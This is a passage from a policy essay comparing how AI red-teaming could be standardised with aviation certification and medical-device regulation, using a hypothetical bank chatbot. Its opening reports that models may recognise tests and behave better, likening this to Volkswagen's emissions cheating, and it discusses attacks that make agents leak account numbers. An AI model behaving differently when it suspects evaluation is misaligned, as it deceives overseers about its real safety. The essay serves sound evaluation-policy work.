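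**A model may recognise the test** and behave better than usual. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in official emissions tests until US regulators exposed it in 2015, though engineers had programmed them to do so. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes told the testers it thought they were testing it. Extra prompts do little to solve the problem. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it recognises a test, all its answers reflect that strategy, so a thousand clean answers provide little more evidence than one.

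Testers can make the test look more like ordinary use. For their coding tasks, Dziemian and colleagues used copies of real software projects and conversations based on genuine transcripts. The bank could give its fictitious customers plausible names and transaction histories, and mix the attacks with copies of everyday enquiries. It could also check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although finding none would prove little. This problem has the least satisfactory remedy of the three, because nobody can be sure that a disguise has worked.

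**Developers can train to a published test.** They may do so honestly, since training a model on known attacks is a sensible way to protect it. But the model may learn to resist those attacks and few others. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke came from training on known attacks.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, which it trained on attacks from GPT-Red, show how much the choice of test can matter. The model resisted every human attack in the collection from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, so it would have earned a perfect score under a standard that used only that collection. When GPT-Red devised new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. On other attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the failure rate ranged from 11% to almost 50% across sets, although some of those failures were scoring errors.

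The obvious remedy is to keep the test items secret. The organisers of the spring 2025 competition planned a private leaderboard, and Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment and only 95 of the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its Canadian counterpart favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help attackers or end up in training data. (Whether a test with legal force may have secret parts is a separate question.)

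However, the attacks don't stay secret. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models so that it could fix the models, which makes those attacks much less useful for the next test. They intend to hold a new competition every quarter. Hiding the exact wording also isn't enough if the developer has trained on very similar attacks, so Kaur would have testers also report the success rate for whole families of attack that the developer has not seen.

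### ZEW's proposal to measure effort

Economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, have suggested a different thing to measure. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a policy paper of April 2024, accept that nobody can rule out unwanted behaviour completely. They want red-teaming to establish how difficult it is to produce such behaviour in a particular setting, using the money spent or the attackers' level of skill as a measure of effort. (Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, scores attackers' effort in a similar way.)

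For the bank, the result might be that two experienced attackers needed nine days to get the first account number. That is more useful to a manager or regulator than a rate of 3%, because they can ask whether a criminal would make that effort. Measuring effort also gives the team a reason to keep going and, if it finds nothing, shows the reader how hard it tried. But an effort rating goes out of date quickly, because if somebody releases a tool as good as GPT-Red, the same work could take an hour of computing.

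The proposal separates four roles. Red teamers attack the model, and validators decide whether an attack worked and how serious the result is. An organiser recruits both groups and provides the infrastructure, and the developer supplies the model and pays. The first team in the bank example broke this separation because it chose its own definition of a leak.

Red teamers would earn more for attacks that are more harmful or more novel. The developer's bill would rise with the number of failures, so the developer would have a reason to test thoroughly beforehand. ZEW compares this to companies paying for their own financial audits. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because auditors are sometimes lenient with the clients who pay them.

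Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested part of the scheme in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. In two online experiments, they asked people to make a small chatbot write harassing messages. One group earned bonuses based on how harassing the messages were, while the other group's bonuses also depended on how different each message was from earlier ones. The economists expected the second group to do better on a combined measure of harassment and novelty, but it did worse in both experiments. Its members tried more varied prompts but got less harassing messages.

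The paper is an unfinished draft, and its participants were not professional red teamers. Its harassment scores came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which agreed least with the human reader in Wan and colleagues' comparison, though that comparison covered other kinds of harm. Among messages above a minimum level of harassment, the group with the novelty bonus produced more novel ones, so a scheme that paid for novelty only once an attack had caused real harm might work better. It would be premature to write either version into a standard.

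### What a standard could fix

For the bank's agent, a standard could reasonably require the following:

1. Before testing, the bank writes down who the attackers are, what they know, what they can reach and exactly what counts as a leak. Someone outside the attacking team judges the results.
2. Three separate teams with stated experience each spend ten working days on the agent. Each team must also break a deliberately faulty version, or its clean result doesn't count. Automated tools add 3,000 attempts, spread over at least 500 scenarios.
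3. The teams keep every attempt, including the failures, along with the model version and settings.
4. The report gives the number of leaks and attempts for each scenario, the effort needed for the first leak, and the judge's error rate on a sample that people have checked by hand. If there were no leaks, it gives the upper limit.
5. The bank replays old attacks after every update and commissions new campaigns after major changes, or at least once a year.

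The numbers are invented and a committee could dispute them, but an inspector could check every item. The reporting rules alone would be a considerable improvement on current practice. In nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful answer, but the model had answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic did not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

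A standard cannot require testers to have good ideas. The most widely usable attack in Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and every version of it came from one participant. If that person had not taken part, the organisers might have missed it. A standard can require minimum experience and several independent teams, which makes it more likely that the testers will include such a person but doesn't guarantee it.

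Coverage is just as hard to prescribe. A team can list the kinds of attack it tried, and a standard can require certain known kinds. But nobody has a list of all possible attacks, so nobody can say what share a test has covered.

A pass mark is possible for some failures. The bank could feasibly run the 2,995 clean, independent attempts needed to have at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that leaks once in 1,000 attempts. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts, it would need about 300,000. For very rare and catastrophic failures, Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

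Even the affordable pass mark is fair only if every bank's agent faces the same attacks, and developers will sooner or later train their models on those attacks. The standards body can replace the attacks each year, but then an agent that leaked once in 1,000 attempts last year and once in 2,000 this year may have had an easier test.

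## What does aircraft certification show?

Aviation probably comes closer than any other industry to having an international body that sets binding safety rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards that apply in its 193 member states unless a state formally opts out. ICAO leaves aircraft certification and manufacturer inspections to national authorities, and the US authority delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX exposed problems with that arrangement.

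### How far ICAO's power goes

ICAO's powers come from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention. Article 37 directs ICAO to adopt standards on subjects such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control. Articles 38 and 90 set out the procedure:

1. ICAO's Council, which has 36 member states, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, so 24 states are enough.
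2. ICAO sends the standard to all member states. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of states disapprove. According to ICAO, a majority has never done so.
3. A state that can't or won't comply must notify ICAO of the differences between its own rules and the standard. ICAO then informs all the other states.

ICAO says a standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption, which is faster than most work at ISO. More importantly, a government that says nothing about an ICAO standard is treated as having accepted it, whereas it can ignore an ISO standard without telling anyone. States can't opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, because Article 12 applies them there.

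The formal penalties are weak. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only two, both of which can follow a dispute between states. The Assembly can suspend a state's voting rights, and states must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling. Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains that ICAO itself can't close a country's airspace or shut down a route.

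Even so, Albisinni (2022) describes ICAO's standards as highly effective, although they are not formally binding. One likely reason is that airlines need to land abroad. Every aircraft on an international flight must have a certificate of airworthiness from the state where it is registered. Other states must recognise the certificate if the registering state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft fell short of an international standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft may enter another state only with that state's permission.

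Suppose an AI counterpart of ICAO adopted the clause from the earlier example, "The provider shall carry out adversarial testing before release." A government that disliked the clause could opt out by sending a letter. Its AI companies would then need permission from every other member state to sell there, while companies from complying states could sell freely. The clause would put considerable pressure on that government, although nobody could fine it.

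### What happens to a state that fails an audit

ICAO also audits governments. Its auditors ask a standard set of questions, such as whether the state has a suitable aviation law, employs qualified inspectors and follows up on the problems those inspectors find. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

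ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives states an average score of 68.67% for 2022 to 2024. States scored lowest on resolving known safety issues (57.14%) and also scored below the average on monitoring the companies they had licensed (63.07%). ICAO chooses which states to audit partly by risk, so these scores may be lower than a worldwide average. Ten of roughly a hundred audits and follow-up visits were postponed at the state's request.

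The most serious finding in an ICAO safety audit is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting an airline, for example, operate below the minimum requirements and put international aviation at immediate risk. ICAO gives the details to all member states, and if the state doesn't fix the problem quickly, ICAO publishes a red flag. ICAO generally publishes safety results but keeps its security audits confidential because they could help an attacker. A red-team report on a bank's AI agent is more like a security audit.

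ICAO leaves any further action to other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* overview. ICAO gave Thailand a red flag in June 2015, when only 12 other states had one, GantNews reported. That December the FAA lowered Thailand's rating to Category 2, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. This had little immediate effect because Thai Airways had ended its only American route in October, according to Business Travel News.

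Mexico had more to lose when the FAA downgraded its safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*. The FAA sent experts to help, and Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023 (FAA).

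ICAO's standards therefore have the most force when a country with a large market acts on them. An AI standards body could rely on the EU or the United States in the same way, but it would then also depend on their politics.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

A national or regional authority, such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, approves each new design through **type certification**. For a large airliner, the process is roughly as follows:

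1. The manufacturer applies, and the authority decides which rules the design must meet. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the authority writes special conditions for it.
2. The two sides agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
3. The manufacturer carries out the work. Some tests have a plain pass mark. The structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the exits.
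4. The authority, or someone acting for it, checks the evidence and issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness.
5. The authority continues to supervise the design after delivery, which is known as continuing airworthiness. The manufacturer must report certain failures, and the authority can order repairs through an "airworthiness directive". An airline can't legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with the directive.

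Industry standards come in at step 2. For software, the main one is DO-178C, which the American non-profit RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance, but a manufacturer may use another method if it can persuade the FAA that the method is adequate. This makes the arrangement looser than incorporation by reference.

DO-178C requires more evidence for software whose failure would do more harm. The manufacturer first assesses how severe a failure could be, and that severity determines the software's level.

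| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | Minimum coverage of the code by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

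An example helps explain the last column. A program might push the aircraft's nose down if the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At Level C, one test in which all three conditions are true is enough, because it makes the program carry out the command. Level B needs a second test in which the program correctly does nothing. Level A needs four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false in each, to show that every condition makes a difference.

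DO-178C requires evidence of how carefully people specified, wrote and checked the software, rather than a measured failure rate. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

AI developers can't simply borrow these coverage rules. A language model has no line of code that determines when to reveal an account number, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. A single harmless prompt runs nearly every line of the program that operates the model, so it would come close to full coverage at Level C without giving any evidence about leaks.

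### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every calculation for every aircraft, and US law lets it delegate the work. At Boeing, it relied on "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who were permitted to decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the rules. They were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while being paid by the company whose aircraft they were assessing.

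The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, traces several chances to catch the problem:

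- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed with the plan.
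- In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.
- In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board.

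More thorough testing of the code would probably not have prevented this. A program that receives a false reading from its only sensor can pass all four of the Level A tests described above and still push the nose down at the wrong moment. The errors came earlier, in the decision to rely on one sensor and in the judgement of how dangerous a failure would be. Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that doing so would have drawn closer FAA scrutiny. When the evidence required depends on a severity grade, grading too low means requiring too little evidence, and Boeing had a commercial reason to grade low.

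Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees, in June 2019 and March 2020, both after the crashes.

Delegation was only part of the problem. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and that the agency's offices had failed to share information about MCAS. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Replacing every Boeing representative with a government engineer would not have solved the second problem. Boeing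 also had no legal duty to give the FAA the result of the 2012 simulator test, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations.

**Congress kept delegation but changed its terms** in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each new representative and provides advisers whom representatives can contact directly, and the act prohibits managers from interfering with representatives' work. Before the FAA delegates decisions on a critical design feature, it must itself check the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation against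 its representatives, since managers could still influence matters such as pay.

### Where AI differs

Aircraft designs change slowly. Authorities first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative in half a century. An AI developer may change a model several times in a year, and the software around it even more often. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the leading AI companies and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

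Aviation regulators can also fail to reassess a change, as they did before the MAX disaster. The FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to an old certificate, and its officials missed a late redesign of one component. An AI regulator that receives monthly updates will find it harder to keep track of changes than aviation authorities do in a programme that lasts years.

Aviation also relies on well-understood physics. Engineers know how load bends a wing, so they can infer a good deal about lesser loads from a test at one and a half times the expected load. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting which wording will make a language model leak data. Unlike a gust of wind, an attacker studies a chat agent and tries another approach.

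If an aircraft crash kills or seriously injures anyone, the Chicago Convention requires the state where it happened to hold an inquiry. The state of registration can send observers and receives the findings. Some AI laws require companies to report serious incidents to their own government, but no treaty gives foreign investigators the right to attend the inquiry. Aviation's system has gaps too. Accident investigation was the weakest of the eight areas in ICAO's recent audits, at 56.05%. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew regained control of the same aircraft by switching off power to the part that MCAS was moving. Their captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

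There is also no AI treaty like the Chicago Convention. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but doesn't create a body to adopt technical standards. Even if governments created one, they would have trouble enforcing its standards at the border. An aircraft has to land somewhere, but a company can offer a model over the internet from abroad or publish its weights for anyone to download. A regulator could order the bank's provider to repair a hosted agent, much as the FAA orders airlines to repair aircraft, but it couldn't do much about thousands of private copies of a downloaded model.

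### What could carry over

A red-teaming standard could copy DO-178C's grading without its rules on code. A bank's own staff might run automated attacks on an agent that only tells customers when a branch is open. An agent that reads account data might need a team independent of its developers, and one that transfers money might need several outside teams and a long campaign. The 737 MAX suggests that somebody other than the bank should approve the grade, and that the bank should have to request a new one whenever it gives the agent more power. Otherwise the bank could have the agent graded as a source of information and add payments later.

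The 2012 simulator test supports a duty to disclose alarming results even when no rule required the test. If a bank's employee extracts an account number in an informal trial, the regulator should hear about it along with the results of the official exercise. Such a duty could discourage companies from looking for problems, so the law would have to punish concealment much more severely than the flaw. Testers would also need a way to contact the regulator without going through their managers.

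AI would need a faster version of continuing airworthiness. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with automated monitoring of a model's behaviour. Replacing the model underlying the bank's agent, for example, could suspend the agent's certificate until a new team had attacked the system.

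Governments could try parts of ICAO's system before they agree on a treaty. A group of countries could accept one another's red-team reports if the tests met a common minimum, and each could publish where its rules differed. They could also let a joint body audit their AI regulators. Its auditors could ask for ten red-team reports a regulator had received in the past year and find out what it had done about each, without having to break into any models themselves.

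## What does the regulation of medical devices show?

The United States and the European Union both use technical standards and private assessors to keep unsafe medical devices off the market, but they differ in who makes the final decision. In the US, private laboratories may run the tests, but a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a riskier device can go on sale. In the EU, that decision rests largely with "notified bodies", mostly private companies that the manufacturer chooses and pays. One notified body certified a French maker of breast implants for 12 years, and the manufacturer used a cheap, unapproved gel for more than seven of them. The EU then made its rules for assessors much stricter, and soon had a shortage of assessors.

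### Private laboratories, public decision

The FDA publishes a list of standards that it recognises. A manufacturer can submit a declaration of conformity, stating that its device meets one of them, instead of all the underlying test data. Using a recognised standard is normally optional, but the FDA has made one compulsory. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's rules have incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, on quality management, since 2 February 2026, when that edition was almost ten years old.

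A declaration is only as good as the test behind it, so the FDA set up the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA). It works like this:

1. The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which are organisations that check laboratories.
2. An accreditation body examines a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and against the FDA's own specifications.
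3. The laboratory applies to the FDA, which makes a separate decision on whether to accept it.
4. A manufacturer pays the laboratory to test a device, then sends the FDA a declaration and a summary of the results. The FDA does not intend to ask further questions about the test method.
5. The FDA decides whether the device can go on sale.

According to the FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025*, the scheme had five accreditation bodies and 102 laboratories at the end of 2025. The agency received 136 applications with ASCA results that year, up from 82 the year before, and asked for a complete test report only once. These applications are still a small share of the total, since the FDA receives more than 3,000 a year of the most common type alone.

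The FDA also audits the laboratories itself. Of the four it had audited, it had removed two from the scheme, and the other two cases were still open. If the FDA chose those four because it already doubted them, the rest may be much better. But all four had satisfied both an accreditation body and the FDA before they joined.

ASCA covers electrical safety and biocompatibility (whether a material harms the body). In one biocompatibility test, a technician soaks the material in a liquid and checks whether the liquid damages living cells. A second laboratory can repeat that test by following the written method. The scheme doesn't cover attacks on a device's software, which are much harder to repeat.

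### Penetration tests for connected devices

Congress dealt with such attacks in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which it passed in December 2022, according to *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB port is enough, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online.

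A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security, and it must release regular patches and fix critical weaknesses as soon as possible. It must also list the device's software components.

The parts of the section that set out these duties don't mention penetration testing, but the FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers submit a penetration test report. The report should cover the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods, and findings. For an insulin pump that patients control from a phone, the report might state that two outside specialists in Bluetooth security spent 15 days trying to change the dose, and list every weakness they found.

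The guidance sets no minimum number of days for testing and no pass mark. To stop manufacturers from filtering the results, it asks them to submit an outside tester's original report instead of their own summary. It also asks them to justify any decision to leave a weakness unfixed and, if they postpone a repair, to state when the patch will reach devices already in use. The FDA notes that a fault too unlikely to matter in ordinary software may need fixing if an attacker can exploit it. It recommends further tests after release, for example once a year.

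All of this is formally advice, but the pump can't go on sale until the FDA is satisfied, so a manufacturer that leaves out the report has to persuade the agency in some other way. This arrangement resembles the middle option for the bank's customer-service agent, in which a regulator reads the red-team report and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That option would let the bank's testers choose their attacks, but someone at the regulator would have to recognise a weak test.

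A company can also face legal claims over poor security after its product is on the market. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations that it had sold systems with security weaknesses to US agencies.

### How notified bodies work

In the EU, manufacturers of the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, declare for themselves that their products comply with the law. For a riskier device, the manufacturer hires a notified body, which a national authority has designated to assess that kind of product. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, examines the design file. It checks them against the legal requirements and any harmonised standards the manufacturer has followed, which carry the usual presumption of conformity. If satisfied, it issues a certificate,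 and the manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU, normally without approval from any government agency.

In the EU, a manufacturer can choose any suitable notified body, and if it finds one too strict or too expensive, it can take its next product to another. The FDA also charges manufacturers fees, but they cannot switch to another regulator in the US.

A public regulator's decision does not guarantee that a product is safe. The FDA cleared one of DePuy's ASR metal hip implants without requiring a clinical trial, because it resembled devices already on sale. In 2010 the company recalled about 93,000 ASR implants worldwide after too many patients needed a second operation.

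### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. In October 1997 TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company acting as PIP's notified body, approved its quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and issued a certificate in March 2004. The file listed a medical silicone gel from an American supplier, Nusil.

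By then PIP had been using a different gel for more than a year. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, the criminal investigation established that the company filled implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel from October 2002. It deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records, and employees hid the evidence when they knew that auditors were coming. But they did not falsify the records for the Nusil gel, which showed that PIP bought none in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants.

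TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits but did not notice the mismatch. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that TÜV never tested the implants, because EU law required it to certify the quality system. TÜV argues that it was a victim of the fraud, and the French criminal courts agreed. In the civil case, it also argued that comparing gel with implants was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil products. An auditor would have had to separate the orders and allow for stock left over from earlier years.

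That is a fair point about a small shortfall, but it is much less persuasive when purchases for a whole year are zero. The French judges called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. They added that TÜV could have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

According to *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, a report in the French doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV made 13 inspections between 1997 and January 2010 without finding any breach of the rules. But in a second judgment on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) noted that auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had found serious, recurring problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints. The auditors played these problems down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The subsidiary had also grown so close to PIP over the years that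 it managed PIP's commercial relationship with the German company and set that company's fee.

French government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the company had sold nearly a million defective implants since 2001 and that there were around 400,000 victims, most of them in Latin America. An earlier article in the same newspaper, *Prothèses PIP*, put the number of women with the implants at 300,000. About 30,000 were in France, where more than half had the implants removed. By 2015, some 7,500 French women had suffered a rupture, leak, inflammation or similar problem. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud.

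An auditor who certifies the bank's AI management system without attacking its agent is in much the same position as TÜV. Suppose the provider shows evaluators an agent that runs on an expensive, well-protected model, then switches real customers to a cheap one. An auditor wouldn't discover the switch by reading the testing policy, but could discover it from the invoices if the provider paid nothing for the approved model in a year when its agent handled 20,000 conversations.

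### Schmitt and the French lawsuits

PIP had no money left, and its insurance covered only €3 million in total. That came to about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study. Many women therefore sued TÜV.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received her implants in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. According to the EU court's press release on case C-219/15, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. If there was evidence that a device might break the rules,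 however, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. Their work was meant to protect patients, but national law would determine whether a patient could claim damages from them.

That last point led to opposite outcomes in France and Germany. In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim, as DW reported. TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, and the last German claim failed in 2023. TÜV describes the German courts as unanimous, but in February 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that a notified body could be liable to patients even without a contract, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020), a notice from the industry's trade association. German patients could therefore claim damages in principle, but none of them won any.

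In France the case went back and forth for a decade:

- **November 2013:** A court in Toulon held TÜV liable and ordered it to pay 1,700 women €3,000 each as an advance.
- **July 2015:** The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. TÜV had already paid €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015).
- **October 2018:** The Cour de cassation overturned that ruling and sent the case to Paris.
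- **February 2021:** In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Paris court followed in May.
- **May 2023:** The Cour de cassation confirmed that both the German company and its French subsidiary had been at fault, but sent much of the rest to a court in Lyon.

The main problem was the date from which TÜV should pay. The court in Aix chose April 2001, before PIP started using the unapproved gel. The court in Paris chose September 2006, although the missing gel purchases were visible in 2004, and several hundred women lost their claims because of that later date. The Cour de cassation also confirmed that women outside the EU could claim, since the CE mark had encouraged them, too, to trust the implants.

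Some women did receive larger sums. In 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 of them an average of €16,555, their lawyers told Reuters (*Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report that French judges held the certifier liable again in two rulings in 2024. But TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* notes that the Lyon judgments can be appealed again. A remedy this slow would be little comfort to an injured bank customer.

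### What the EU repaired

The EU began tightening supervision in 2013 and set stricter rules in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Several of these rules address a particular failure in the PIP case, and most have a fairly obvious counterpart for AI.

| Weakness | Rule in the 2017 regulation | Possible rule for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| PIP knew when auditors were coming | At least one unannounced audit every five years, besides yearly visits | Attack the live agent without warning the provider |
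| Nobody tested the implants | Auditors test samples during unannounced audits | Test the version that customers use, not a copy prepared for evaluators |
| Nobody compared gel with implants | For the riskiest devices, auditors check, where appropriate, that quantities of materials match the finished products | Compare model invoices and logs with the number of conversations |
| Auditors became close to the manufacturer | As a general rule, nobody leads audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row | Change the lead evaluator regularly |
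| National authorities supervised notified bodies unevenly | Experts from the Commission and other countries join the inspection of each candidate | Foreign regulators help to assess evaluators |

The last of these rules introduced joint assessments. Before the reform, a single member state could designate a notified body whose certificates were valid in every other state, so one lenient authority could weaken the whole system. Now the national authority and a joint team both inspect each candidate body, which must also show that it employs enough qualified staff. Authorities repeat the full assessment periodically.

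Under the regulation, manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, so one that audits strictly can still lose customers. Surprise visits and joint assessments make leniency riskier for a notified body, but they don't remove the commercial incentive for it.

### Too few assessors

The stricter rules created a bottleneck. Existing notified bodies had to apply again under the new regulation, and so did manufacturers whose devices already had certificates. In 2012 the EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only 20 had qualified.

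By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were still due to expire, about 17,000 of them in the first five months of 2024. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. At the pace of the first year and a half, replacing all the old certificates would have taken well over ten years.

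Doctors warned that manufacturers were dropping products that sold in small numbers, such as heart catheters for newborns, because recertification cost more than the products earned. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline, allowing manufacturers that had applied in time to keep selling higher-risk devices under old certificates until the end of 2027 and other devices until the end of 2028. The new rules will therefore take full effect more than 18 years after inspectors found the gel at PIP.

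The number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50 by 2025. In December 2025 the Commission proposed further relief, including ending the five-year limit on certificates, which would leave assessors more time for new devices.

The delay doesn't prove that the stricter rules were a mistake, since patients may have been better off without some of the notified bodies that disappeared. But the EU made it harder to qualify as an assessor just as it gave assessors a whole market to reassess. Legislators could easily do the same with AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. They could require red-teaming for the riskiest systems first, and for others only when enough evaluators have qualified. If they set one date for everyone, they will probably have to postpone it or accept weaker evaluators.

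### Software that changes after approval

Unlike a breast implant, medical software changes after it goes into use. If every update needed a new application, manufacturers might leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork. The same 2022 law that created section 524B therefore allows a **predetermined change control plan**. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again.

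FDA guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts: a list of the changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on scans from more hospitals. Before each release, it would test the new version on 1,000 scans not used in training. The new version would have to catch at least 95% of strokes, with no more false alarms than before. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would need a new application, because the plan can't change the device's purpose.
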